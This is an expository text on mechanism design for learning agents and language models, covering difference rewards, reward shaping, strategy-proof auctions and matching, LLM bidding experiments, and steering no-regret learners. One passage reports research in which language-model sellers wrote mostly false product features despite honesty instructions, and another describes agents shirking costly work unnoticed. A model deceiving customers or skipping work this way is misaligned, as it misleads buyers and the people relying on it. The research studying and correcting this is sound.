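A VCG participant ends up with their own contribution to the group, which is the total value with them minus the best total value without them. An agent with a difference reward also ends up with its own contribution, and neither can control the part that is subtracted. The agent therefore cannot gain by lowering the group's result, for the same reason that a VCG participant cannot gain by lying.

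VCG and difference rewards account for a participant's absence differently. In the earlier sale of two items, B had a net gain of 3 under VCG, which takes into account that both items would have gone to A without B. A difference reward would remove B and leave everything else unchanged. Only C's 7 would remain of the total value of 13, so B would receive 6.

The sum of the rewards is also less of a problem for an engineer. When two robots open the vault and the third does a small job, the group's result is 11. Each robot at the vault receives 10, because the other could not have opened it alone, and the third receives 1, so the rewards add up to 21. The designer had to cover a similar gap under VCG in the piano sale, but an engineer can hand out 21 points for a result of 11 without having to cover the difference.

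### Faster learning or a different equilibrium?

An engineer may add a reward to help agents learn sooner what they would have learned anyway, or to make them behave differently. Potential-based shaping suits only the first purpose, because it leaves the equilibria unchanged. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, every pair of choices ends the game, so a potential adds the same amount to an agent's reward whatever the agents choose, and defecting remains dominant. If the game repeats indefinitely, mutual cooperation can also be an equilibrium, and shaping may help the agents reach it. Devlin and Kudenko cite work by Babes and Littman in which one shaped agent led an unshaped one to behaviour that earned more on average.

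A fine of more than 2 for defecting changes the equilibrium because the agent never gets the fine back. Difference rewards also change the equilibrium. The two players' payoffs add up to 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. Defecting therefore lowers the total by 1 if the other player cooperates and by 3 if the other player defects, so an agent that receives its difference reward in place of its own payoff always does better by cooperating. But if the agents were already sharing the group's total, switching to difference rewards would leave the equilibria of this one-round game unchanged and only make the signal clearer.

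Engineers can change the equilibrium by accident. Devlin and Kudenko trained another set of agents on their matching game with bonuses that the agents never had to give back: 10 for entering the risky branch and 30 for mismatching there. Mismatching then earned 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, while matching earned 10 + 10 = 20 and the safe branch earned 9. The agents learned to mismatch, the one outcome they had never settled on under potential-based shaping.

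### Recent work on rewards for groups

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats potentials as a way to shorten the wait between an action and its reward, and difference rewards as a way to show which agent was responsible. The paper reports earlier work by Devlin and others in which combining the two sped up learning without changing the equilibria.

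Other researchers have tried to avoid writing a potential function by hand. *ARMS* (2026) generates shaping rewards automatically for groups that seldom receive reward, and includes a proof about when changing the rewards preserves the Nash equilibria. In its experiments, the method did better than ordinary potential-based shaping and no shaping, partly because the agents explored more before settling on a strategy.

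*MARS-RA* (2026) ranks agents by how much they have contributed and turns the ranking into a potential, which gives each state a score. The scores change during training, but the added rewards still cancel out if an agent leaving a state gives back the same amount it received on entering. The guarantee does not extend to planners that adjust rewards during learning to change what the agents do.

Difference rewards require an estimate of what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Engineers with a simulator can get this estimate by replaying the event with the agent's action changed. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) trains simulated firefighting agents on difference rewards, computed by replaying one step without a given agent's suppression, and compares these with shared and local rewards under the same learning algorithm.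 When replays take too much computation, engineers can train a neural network to estimate the counterfactual result, as the COMA method did in 2018.

Replaying only one step weakens the guarantee because the agent's earlier actions helped create the state in which that step begins. The agent can therefore influence the result that the engineer subtracts. For example, if a smaller fire makes the agent's next contribution look smaller, the agent may gain by letting the fire grow. Wolpert and Tumer's definition avoids this by also removing everything the agent's action later affected, but this is much harder to calculate.

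Researchers now apply the same method to teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) scores a team's joint answer with and without one model, then rewards that model with the difference. The Shapley value, a more thorough alternative, averages a member's contribution over all possible smaller teams. With ten agents, it requires considering 1,024 combinations, while the simpler method needs at most one extra result per agent.

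*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) studies agents that can skip costly work without the others noticing, a problem economists call moral hazard. Its method, CREDIT, builds situations that look identical to an agent but differ in some hidden fact. It replays the whole task with and without the agent looking up that fact, then scores the lookup by how much it improves the result, minus the lookup's cost. CREDIT uses this score to choose between revised versions of the agents' written instructions, so it steers the agents without retraining their models.

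Removing a language model from a team can give a misleading measure of the model's contribution. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several agents each examine one region of a medical image, and another combines their findings into a report. When the researchers deleted one agent's findings, the combining agent received an incomplete set, which never happens in normal use. The change in the report's score therefore reflected both the missing agent's contribution and how well the combining agent worked with incomplete findings.

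## How closely do people and language models follow the incentives?

An engineer who trains an agent can choose its reward, but people have their own motives, and a finished language model has whatever tendencies its developer's training left in it. A designer can offer payoffs to people or finished models, but has to predict how they will respond. Strategy-proof mechanisms are a good test of whether participants rationally pursue their own interests, because those who do should report the truth whatever they expect the others to do. Participants who lie have misunderstood the rule, distrust it or want something other than the best result for themselves.

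### Overbidding in second-price auctions

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether a bid is honest, because bidders' values are private. In 1987 the economist John Kagel and colleagues solved this by telling each person what a fictitious prize was worth to them and paying the winner that value minus the price. Each person took part in 30 consecutive auctions, either sealed-bid second-price auctions or ascending ones. In theory, the price in both formats should equal the second-highest value. According to *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024), this happened in 76 per cent of the ascending auctions but in no more than 20 per cent of the sealed-bid ones. Prices in the sealed-bid auctions were still far from the prediction after 30 rounds.

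Kagel and Dan Levin found in 1993 that the usual mistake is to bid too much. A higher bid makes winning more likely and often leaves the price unchanged, so it can seem to cost nothing. Bidders can repeat the mistake many times before noticing it, because it rarely changes the result. Suppose a bidder bids 50 dollars for a prize worth 40 to them, and two rivals bid their true values, which are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The extra 10 dollars change the result only when the higher rival bid is between 40 and 50, which happens in 9 per cent of auctions. The bidder then loses about 5 dollars, or 47 cents per auction on average.

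### Deferred acceptance

Public schools don't auction their places. Many school systems instead use deferred acceptance, a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962:

1. Each student submits a ranking of schools. Each school has a priority order over students.
2. Every student applies to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest.
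3. Each rejected student applies to the next school on their list. Schools compare new applicants with those they are already holding, and may drop someone they had kept.
4. When there are no more rejections, the provisional places become final.

Suppose schools X, Y and Z have one place each. Ann and Ben both rank them X, Y, Z, while Cal ranks them Y, X, Z. School X gives priority to Ben, then Ann, then Cal. School Y gives priority to Ann, then Cal, then Ben. In the first round, X keeps Ben and rejects Ann, and Y keeps Cal. Ann then applies to Y, which drops Cal for her. Cal applies to X, is rejected, and ends up at Z.

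Ann lost nothing by ranking X first under deferred acceptance, where honest ranking is a dominant strategy for the students. Under the Boston mechanism, an older rule that Boston's public schools used, every acceptance is final. Cal would have taken Y's only place in the first round and Ann would have ended up at Z, so she would have done better to rank Y first.

The National Resident Matching Program, which assigns new American doctors to hospitals, uses a version of deferred acceptance in which the doctors apply. Because the program makes an adjustment for couples, about one applicant in 10,000 could gain by misreporting their preferences. The program advises everyone to rank honestly, but Li reports that 17 per cent of applicants in one survey said they had not. In a separate experiment with money at stake, 23 per cent of medical students who had recently gone through the match submitted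 a false ranking to the same algorithm.

Some false rankings do the applicant no harm, such as leaving out a hospital that would never have accepted them. Others can only hurt the applicant, such as ranking a degree programme without a scholarship above the same programme with one. Some applicants in Israel and Hungary did this, although the scholarship was worth thousands of euros.

Applicants also have some reason to distrust official advice. The matching program once wrongly claimed that honest ranking was best under an earlier algorithm, and Google made the same mistake about its advertising auctions.

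### Obvious strategy-proofness

In 2017 Li proposed an explanation for why people play some strategy-proof mechanisms much better than others. To see that honest bidding is best in a sealed-bid auction, a bidder has to compare the results of two different bids against each set of bids the rivals might make, but an ascending auction doesn't require this.

Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if, at any point where a participant might first depart from it, the worst possible result of following it is at least as good as the best possible result of departing. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if honesty is obviously dominant. For a bidder who values the item at 40 dollars, the comparison looks like this:

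| Decision | Worst result of honesty | Best result of departing | Is honesty obviously best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bid: 40 (honest) or 50 | Loses, gains 0 | Wins at a price near 0, gains almost 40 | No |
| Clock at 30: stay (honest) or quit | Loses later, gains 0 | Gains 0 | Yes |
| Clock at 41: quit (honest) or stay | Gains 0 | Loses the auction later, gains 0 | Yes |

The sealed bid fails the test because its two results come from different situations. If the rivals had bid almost nothing, a bid of 40 would also have won at that price. To see this, a bidder has to compare both bids against the same rival bids, and Li's definition describes a bidder who doesn't make that comparison.

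Participants can recognise an obviously strategy-proof mechanism without knowing how others' choices affect the result. This was useful when the FCC bought spectrum from television stations, because most stations could not have checked the algorithms that set the falling offers.

The same distinction applies to serial dictatorship, in which people choose items in a random order. If each person picks when their turn comes, taking the best remaining item is obviously right. If everyone instead submits a ranking in advance and a computer picks for them, ranking honestly is still the dominant strategy, but people have to work out why. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, cite truth-telling rates of 60 per cent in Li's 2017 experiment and 40 per cent in a later one.

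An obviously strategy-proof format does not always exist. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved in 2018 that deferred acceptance has no such format in general, though it has one when the schools' priorities meet certain conditions.

### Why does the clock help?

An ascending auction differs from a sealed-bid auction in several ways. *Obviousness around the clock* (Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2022) separated the effects of three of them: bidders see a rising clock, decide while it runs, and learn when rivals drop out. Li's theory attributes the improvement to deciding while the clock runs, but the study found no significant effect from this. The other two features had highly significant effects.

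*Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) describes a similar result. Some people submitted a sealed bid and then watched a clock determine the outcome, which removed about half of the difference in errors between an ordinary sealed-bid auction and an ascending auction in which bidders see rivals leave. They had committed to a bid before the clock started, so obvious strategy-proofness alone predicts no improvement. Li's condition correctly identifies a format that people play well, but it doesn't fully explain why.

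### Language models that bid too little

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran both formats on four language models from 2024 and early 2025. Each auction had three bidders with values between 0 and 49 dollars. The clock auction did not reveal when rivals dropped out, so it gave bidders no extra information about each other. These are the average differences between bid and value, in dollars:

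| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

All four models did better with the clock. Claude's sealed bids were less accurate than their average suggests, because bids that were too high offset others that were too low. Claude's bids were about 2 dollars off when the direction of the error is ignored.

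Unlike people, the models mostly bid too little. They wrote a short plan before each bid, and the most common plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin. This makes sense in a first-price auction. GPT-4o stated this kind of plan in 66 per cent of first-price auctions, 68 per cent of second-price auctions and 60 per cent of third-price auctions. It bid between 82 and 88 per cent of the item's value under all three rules, although it should have bid more than the value under the third-price rule. GPT-4o barely responded to the payment rule, which a designer changes to steer bidders.

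### Prompts that help and prompts that hurt

Zhu and colleagues then kept the sealed-bid format and changed only the prompt. One addition, the payoff tree, explained that a bidder who bids above the others wins and pays the second-highest bid, while one who bids below them loses and pays nothing. Another, the safety text, stated the main point directly: "Your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay." The table shows the average error in dollars, ignoring its direction.

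| Text added to the prompt | Error without it | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff tree | 3.20 | 1.29 |
| Safety text | 3.20 | 1.95 |
| Consider the worst case for each bid | 3.24 | 3.07 |
| Consider what the others will bid | 3.16 | 3.93 |
| Consider what the others think you will bid | 3.16 | 3.87 |
| Adopt a risk-averse attitude | 3.20 | 4.71 |

The payoff tree reduced average underbidding from $2.67 to $1.13, and the safety text reduced it to $1.53. With the clock, it was about $0.50. Both reductions were statistically significant as planned comparisons, but they narrowly missed the usual threshold once the researchers corrected for having tried twenty prompts.

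The safety text worked even better in school choice. Four students ranked four schools, and the models put 4.2 per cent of school pairs in the wrong order. The payoff tree reduced this to 1.7 per cent. The safety text, which included the sentence "Rejections only redirect, never eliminate", reduced it to 0.2 per cent.

Zhu and colleagues also tried an obviously strategy-proof version of deferred acceptance, in which students answer a series of questions, such as whether a given school is their favourite of those left. GPT-4o and Gemini made no errors, Gemma made a few, and Claude got 8.2 per cent of its decisions wrong. These rates can't be compared with the ranking errors, so they don't show whether the format helped.

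Prompting for more thought often increased errors in the rankings. Errors rose to 7.8 per cent when the prompt told students to think one step ahead about being rejected, and to 9.1 per cent when it told them to consider what others believed about them. With the second prompt, Gemma's errors rose from 2.6 to 14.3 per cent. Under deferred acceptance, neither consideration affects which ranking is best. Zhu and colleagues suspect that a model that hasn't recognised this uses the extra considerations to second-guess its honest ranking.

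The models' written plans were a poor guide to whether a prompt had worked. None of the 600 plans written with the auction safety text repeated its point, yet the bids improved. The worst-case prompt increased the share of plans that mentioned worst cases from 2 to 43 per cent, but the bids did not detectably improve.

Just watching a clock improved people's bids, so describing one might help language models. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) gives a prompt that tells bidders to treat a sealed bid as the price at which they would drop out of a simulated clock auction. When Zhu and colleagues tested a clock description, the average error fell from $3.20 to $2.24, but the change was not statistically significant. The description helped Gemma a great deal and harmed Gemini almost as clearly.

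### Stronger models

Zhu and colleagues chose their four models because they still made enough mistakes for a better format to correct. In an appendix, they also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models' ordinary sealed bids were only 3 cents off on average, so the helpful texts had almost nothing to improve. More than half of GPT-5's plans contained a formal argument that honest bidding is a dominant strategy.

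Different wording could still mislead some of the models. One prompt restated the second-price rule by describing the payment as a "price to win" equal to the highest bid by anyone else. Claude Sonnet 5, which had been bidding exactly its value, then missed it by $8.70 on average. In many of its plans, it correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction, which was the wrong mechanism. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while the two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

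Hoshino and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in matching markets with five applicants and five places. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which made profitable lies as easy to find as possible. For the first two mechanisms below, they reused instructions from an earlier experiment with people, and the table compares people and models on the same sets of preferences. The human figures for serial dictatorship come from other experiments with different instructions.

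| Mechanism | Is honesty a dominant strategy? | Honest people | Honest agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | About 55% | 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | About 70% | 87% |
| Serial dictatorship | Yes | 40–60% | 99–100% |

Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance gets some students into schools they prefer by setting aside certain priorities, but a student can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences. People were still more honest under this version than under ordinary deferred acceptance, where honesty is a dominant strategy. The language model agents were more honest under the ordinary version, as expected of rational players.

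Gemini's behaviour under top trading cycles was an exception. In this mechanism, which is also strategy-proof, students in effect swap their priorities at different schools. Gemini reported honestly only about 70 to 90 per cent of the time, less often than under the efficiency-adjusted rule. Context also affected GPT-5.2, which reported honestly less often when the prompt described a job market than when it described the same problem as a choice of schools.

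Some agents named the mechanism or its dominant strategy in their reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither. They may have been recalling a published result, which would make their honesty weaker evidence of how they would respond to a newly invented rule. Claude Sonnet 5's trouble with a reworded auction is another reason to doubt that agents would be as honest under an unfamiliar rule.

### The same payoffs in different words

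Auctions and matching have a clear best action for anyone who cares only about their own result. In a social dilemma, participants may also care about the others' results, and a model's behaviour depends much more on how the prompt describes the situation.

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 scenarios about risks from AI, such as an arms race in autonomous weapons, each structured as one of six simple two-player games. Fifteen language models played against copies of themselves and reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff 61 per cent of the time. In the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, where the rational model predicts that both sides will defect, both sides cooperated 47 per cent of the time on average, with rates ranging from 98 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus to 2 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast.

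When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and gave only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium about 91 per cent of the time. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories also made most models more selfish, though some hardly changed. The rational model can therefore predict a language model's choices well under one description of a game and badly under another.

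Cobben and colleagues then tested six models with five mechanisms: non-binding messages, binding contracts, side payments, penalties for breaking an agreement, and a mediator who privately recommends an action to each player. On average, all five raised the share of socially best outcomes above the 62 per cent baseline, with contracts adding 3 percentage points and the mediator adding 31. But the mechanisms existed only as text in the prompt, and models may respond differently to a real contract or penalty than to a description of one.

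Two of the mechanisms backfired in Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each most wants to go straight while the other swerves, but if neither swerves, they crash. Contracts raised the crash rate from 6 to 38 per cent, and messages raised it to 26 per cent. Models that expected the other driver to swerve often went straight. Going straight is the best response to a driver who will swerve, but it causes a crash when both drivers reason this way.

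A penalty that worsens a model's results may also do little to change its behaviour if the model doesn't connect the penalty with what it did. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a marketplace in which language models wrote product listings. Under competitive pressure, between 63 and 80 per cent of the product features the models added were false, even though the prompt told them to be honest. The researchers then added a penalty in which customer complaints lowered a seller's reputation, which reduced its sales. By itself, this penalty barely changed the rate of false claims.

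The sellers became more honest when they received a short note after each drop in reputation. The note asked them to reconsider what might have caused the drop and did not mention honesty. When it stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run, the share of false claims fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that had lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A general note with the same timing had almost no effect. Explaining in every round that lying would reduce reputation and sales still left the share of false claims near 50 per cent. The sellers acted on the incentive to be honest only when a prompt led them to look for the cause of their losses.

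### What can better presentation repair?

Changing how a mechanism is presented can help when participants would already gain by doing what the designer wants but fail to see it. In a second-price auction, many human bids are likely to be too high, and an ascending clock can bring behaviour much closer to the rational model without changing what anyone wins or pays. For weaker language models, a sentence about the payment rule can have part of the same effect. Stronger models seldom need this help with a familiar mechanism, but a designer should still test the exact wording on the models that will take part.

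Changing how a mechanism is presented cannot remove a real incentive to lie. Under the Boston mechanism, the agents in Hoshino and colleagues' experiment often submitted false rankings, and many of those that did got a place they liked better. People also misreport under this rule, but in an earlier experiment they often failed to find the most profitable lie, even with practice. A designer who replaces human applicants with capable agents can therefore expect them to report honestly more often when honesty is the best strategy, and to manipulate the mechanism more successfully when it isn't. Hoshino and colleagues conclude that markets for such agents may need stricter guarantees of strategy-proofness than markets for people.

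## How much must a designer pay to steer participants who learn as they play?

A clear explanation of a rule can help participants choose well from the first round, but many find their best action only by trial and error. A designer who has promised them payments may have to make some of those payments while they learn.

In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. If both hunt the stag, each gets 4. A hunter who hunts the stag alone gets 0, and anyone who hunts a hare gets 3. It is a Nash equilibrium for both to hunt the stag, and also for both to hunt hares. Hunting the stag is the better choice only for a hunter who thinks the other will hunt it with probability greater than 3/4.

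Monderer and Tennenholtz call their method of steering by promises k-implementation, where *k* is the amount the designer ends up paying. In the stag hunt, the designer can promise slightly more than 3 to anyone left hunting the stag alone. Hunting the stag then yields 4 rather than 3 if the other hunter joins in, and just over 3 rather than 3 if not, so it is the dominant strategy. Both hunters therefore choose the stag and the designer pays nothing, as with the promises that sent two users to different lines.

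The method requires only that participants avoid dominated actions, which are actions that another action always matches and sometimes beats. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026) uses it to design transport incentives without first computing an equilibrium. Finding the cheapest promises gets much harder if the designer would accept any of several outcomes. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that the problem is then NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

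Hunters who are still learning do collect payments. If each hunts the stag half the time, one of them hunts it alone in half of all rounds, and the designer pays about 1.5 per round on average. The total payment depends on how fast they learn.

### Regret

Theorists measure learning by regret, the difference between what a participant earned and what they would have earned by sticking to the best single action throughout:

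$$R(T)=\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a_t)$$

Here *u*ₜ(*a*) is the payoff that action *a* would have given in round *t*, including the designer's payments, and *a*ₜ is the action the participant took. Suppose one hunter chose the stag in 80 of 100 rounds, and the designer paid nothing. The other hunter would have earned 320 by always choosing the stag and 300 by always choosing the hare. If that hunter earned 290, their regret is 30.

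A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the others do. Its total regret can keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. A common example is the multiplicative weights algorithm, which makes an action more likely the more it would have earned so far. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, its total regret is at most about 83 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.008 per round.

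Players can have low regret and still reach a poor result. Two hunters who catch hares in every round have no regret, because either would have got nothing by hunting the stag alone, yet both would have done better by hunting it together.

### Total budgets and budgets per round

In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2024) asked how much a designer must pay to bring such learners to a chosen equilibrium. The designer can pay participants but cannot fine them. Steering succeeds if the average payment and the share of rounds spent away from the target both fall to zero as the number of rounds grows.

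No fixed total budget is enough, however large. The proof describes a pair of players who stay in the worse of two equilibria as long as the designer's offers leave it an equilibrium. When an offer changes that, they switch to actions for which the designer must pay more than half a unit. A designer with a budget of 100 can afford this at most 200 times, after which the players return to the worse equilibrium permanently. They still count as no-regret learners because the regret they are allowed keeps growing and soon exceeds whatever they lost in those rounds.

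A designer can steer participants to a target equilibrium with a fixed limit on each payment but no limit on the total. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The designer pays 1 to a participant who plays their part in the equilibrium when somebody else does not, like the promise to the lone hunter. The designer also pays participants a small bonus α every round they play their part. Without the bonus, a participant could be indifferent between two actions, and a no-regret learner would have no reason to settle on either.

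With the bonus, each departure from the target costs a participant at least α. A participant whose average regret is *r* can therefore depart in at most a share *r*/α of rounds. With *n* participants, somebody departs in at most *nr*/α of rounds, so

$$\text{average payment to each participant}\;\le\;\alpha+\frac{nr}{\alpha}$$

Participants learn faster with a large bonus, but it costs the designer more in every round, while a smaller one leaves them making mistakes for longer, which the designer also pays for. The best compromise is a bonus of about √(*nr*). If total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, as it does for multiplicative weights, the average payment per round then shrinks with the fourth root of that number. Running sixteen times as many rounds halves the average payment but multiplies the total by eight.

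This guarantee tightens slowly. For two participants with regret of at most √*T*, it ensures only that after a million rounds the average payment is below 0.18 and the participants have missed the target in less than 9 per cent of rounds. But it covers every no-regret learner, including ones that seem built to resist steering.

### What the designer can see

In a game with a single simultaneous choice, the designer sees everything that matters. If participants move in turn, the designer may see only the moves they made, not what they would have done in other situations. Zhang, Farina and colleagues showed that a designer who sees complete strategies can still steer participants with a fixed limit on payments per round, by paying each participant enough to make their choices worth what they would have been if everyone else had complied. A fixed limit is not always enough if the designer sees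 only the moves made.

The counterexample is a stag hunt with *n* hunters. In most rounds, one hunter, picked at random, chooses alone and gets 1/2 for a hare or nothing for a stag. In one round out of *n* + 1, on average, the hunters choose in turn, starting with a random hunter. If all choose the stag, each gets 1, but as soon as one chooses a hare, the round ends and everyone gets nothing. Hunters cannot tell which kind of round they are in. All hunters always choosing the stag is the best equilibrium, and all always choosing the hare is another.

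Suppose everybody is choosing hares. The only payment that would eventually stop is one to a hunter who goes first, chooses the stag and sees the next hunter choose a hare. A reward for choosing the stag when alone would never stop, because hunters also do this in the good equilibrium. A given hunter goes first once in *n*(*n* + 1) rounds, while the chance to catch a hare alone comes once in *n* + 1 rounds and is worth 1/2. The payment therefore has to exceed *n*/2. With 20 hunters, that is more than ten times the largest payoff in the game.

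The designer can still succeed if the payment limit can rise with the number of rounds. The scheme pays everyone a little when all comply, and pays a large sum to those who complied when somebody else did not. The average payment now falls only with the eighth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. Simulations by Zhang, Farina and colleagues did better than the theorem guarantees. In most of the games they simulated, a limit of 8 or less brought the learners exactly to the target.

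Payments that shrink towards zero over time cannot keep participants at an equilibrium in which they must randomise, unless the designer also recommends actions to them.

### Paying participants to find out what they want

To set these payments, the designer has to know the participants' payoffs. If somebody responds only to the current offer, the designer can measure how much they prefer action A to action B by raising a payment for B until they switch. But a learner's behaviour also depends on earlier offers. For example, a participant who has earned 50 more than any single action would have given them could do almost anything for the next 50 rounds and still count as a no-regret learner.

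*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) solved this by having the designer play against the participant. The participant tries to maximise the sum of payoff and payment, and the designer adjusts the payments to minimise it. Suppose A is worth 0.7 to the participant and B is worth 0.3, and the designer always splits a total offer of 1 between them. With offers of 0.5 each, A brings 1.2 and B brings 0.8, so the participant leans towards A. The designer then moves money from A to B, because offers for an action the participant seldom takes cost little. The process settles at offers of 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, where both actions bring 1 and neither side can improve. From the difference between the average offers, the designer learns that the participant values A 0.4 more than B.

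The designer can learn only the difference between a participant's payoffs from two actions, since adding the same amount to both would not change what the participant does. With several participants, the designer also sends each of them signals so that it can study one participant at a time. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds, and the total payment rises in proportion to the number of rounds. The number of rounds also grows with the number of possible combinations of actions, which is 1,024 for ten participants with two actions each.

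Once the designer knows the payoffs, steering can begin. Zhang, Chen and colleagues allow payments to continue forever if the result is worth more to the designer than it costs. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start, for example, a designer who values each round of mutual cooperation at 10 would keep paying about 4 per round. They proved that a designer who doesn't know the payoffs at first does as well on average in the long run as one who does. The proof assumes that the payoffs don't change while the designer measures them.

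### When the learning rule is unknown

People may not be no-regret learners, because keeping regret low usually requires taking the whole past into account, and people give too much weight to recent experience. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies participants whose next strategy depends only on their current strategy and current payoffs, including the designer's payments. The designer has a list of possible learning rules and can simulate each of them, but gets only one attempt with the real participants.

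In one experiment, simulated participants played a stag hunt for 500 steps, and the designer did not know whether they learned slowly or quickly. Huang and colleagues trained one payment strategy for slow learners, one for fast learners, and one that updated its estimate of the learning speed during play. The table shows how often each strategy brought participants within 0.01 of the highest total payoff, and how much it paid out.

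| Payment strategy | Slow learners | Fast learners |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for slow learners | 99%, cost 10.6 | 100%, cost 8.2 |
| Trained for fast learners | 13%, cost 7.6 | 100%, cost 5.6 |
| Updates its estimate | 87%, cost 10.5 | 99%, cost 6.1 |

A designer who wrongly assumes that participants learn fast usually fails to steer them. Wrongly assuming that they learn slowly still leads to success, but the designer overpays by almost half. The third strategy avoids most of the failures and most of the overpayment.

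Another experiment had ten participants, some of whom were greedy, meaning that they learned more slowly when payments were high, which prolonged the payments. Each participant could be one of three types, so there were 59,049 possible groups. Greedy participants behaved like everyone else until payments passed a certain level, so the designer had to spend more to identify the types. A trained testing strategy identified them almost perfectly in 30 steps, while randomly varying the payments took more than 300. Both experiments assume that the true learning rule is on the designer's list of possible rules.

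### A planner that looks one step ahead

A designer who can see how participants learn can choose payments to influence their next learning step. The planner in *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) does this with two learning programs playing a social dilemma. It sets rewards and fines of up to 3, aiming to maximise the players' combined payoff, not counting those rewards and fines.

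An ordinary reinforcement-learning planner would struggle with this task. Its payments don't enter the total it is trying to raise, and affect that total only later, by changing what the players learn. Baumann and colleagues therefore had the planner maximise the combined payoff *V* as it would be after the players' next update:

$$V(\theta_1+\Delta\theta_1,\;\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2),\qquad \Delta\theta_i=\eta_i\nabla_i\big(V_i+V_i^{p}\big)$$

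The number θᵢ sets player *i*'s probability of cooperating. *V*ᵢ is that player's payoff from the game, and *V*ᵢᵖ is what they get from the planner. The gradient ∇ᵢ gives the direction to change θᵢ to raise the player's total, and ηᵢ is the size of the step. The planner can thus calculate how a slightly larger reward would change each player's next step and, through it, the combined payoff.

Both players began by cooperating a quarter of the time and played 4,000 rounds. Baumann and colleagues then switched the planner off and let them play 4,000 more. These are the probabilities of mutual cooperation, averaged over ten runs:

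| Game | Without a planner | With the planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Cooperation lasted only in the stag hunt, because that is the only game where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium without the planner. The players needed help to reach that equilibrium, but not to stay there. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player could gain by defecting as soon as the fines ended, and they soon learned to do so. Mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium in Chicken either, but the results there varied widely from run to run. The smaller gain from defecting against a cooperator in Chicken, 0.5 compared with 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, may have slowed the return to defection.

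In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner first rewarded cooperation, then switched to fining defection once cooperation was common, as Oliver's comparison of rewards and fines would suggest. As defections became rare, the amounts it handed out fell towards zero.

Baumann and colleagues also tested planners with less money or less information. A planner that could only move money between the players achieved 98.9 per cent cooperation in Chicken and 91.4 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma, but 69.2 per cent in the stag hunt, where results were very uneven. Redistribution can't make mutual defection worse for both players at once, which would have helped most in the stag hunt. When the planner had to estimate payoffs from play instead of calculating them exactly, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 61.3 per cent and the average payment rose from 0.77 to 3.31 per round. The near-perfect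 results therefore depended on detailed knowledge of two very simple learners.

### Bidders that learn to bid low

Learning can also work against the designer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated two bidding programs that each valued an item at 1 and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. In a single auction, the only equilibrium under either first-price or second-price rules is for both to bid 0.95. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates what each bid is worth, counting both current and later payoffs. A program usually makes the bid with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, then revises its estimate for the bid it made.

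After up to a million auctions, the average revenue was 0.95 under the second-price rule and 0.24 under the first-price rule. The programs did not communicate, and they kept no record of past bids that they could use to reward or punish each other.

Suppose two bidders each bid 0.30 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. One then tries 0.35, wins every time and earns 0.65. The other now earns nothing, tries various bids and may also settle on 0.35. Both then earn only 0.325 on average, less than when both bid 0.30. The first bidder's estimates still reflect how well 0.30 used to do, so it goes back to that bid from time to time. If the other does so at about the same time, both return to bidding 0.30 or less.

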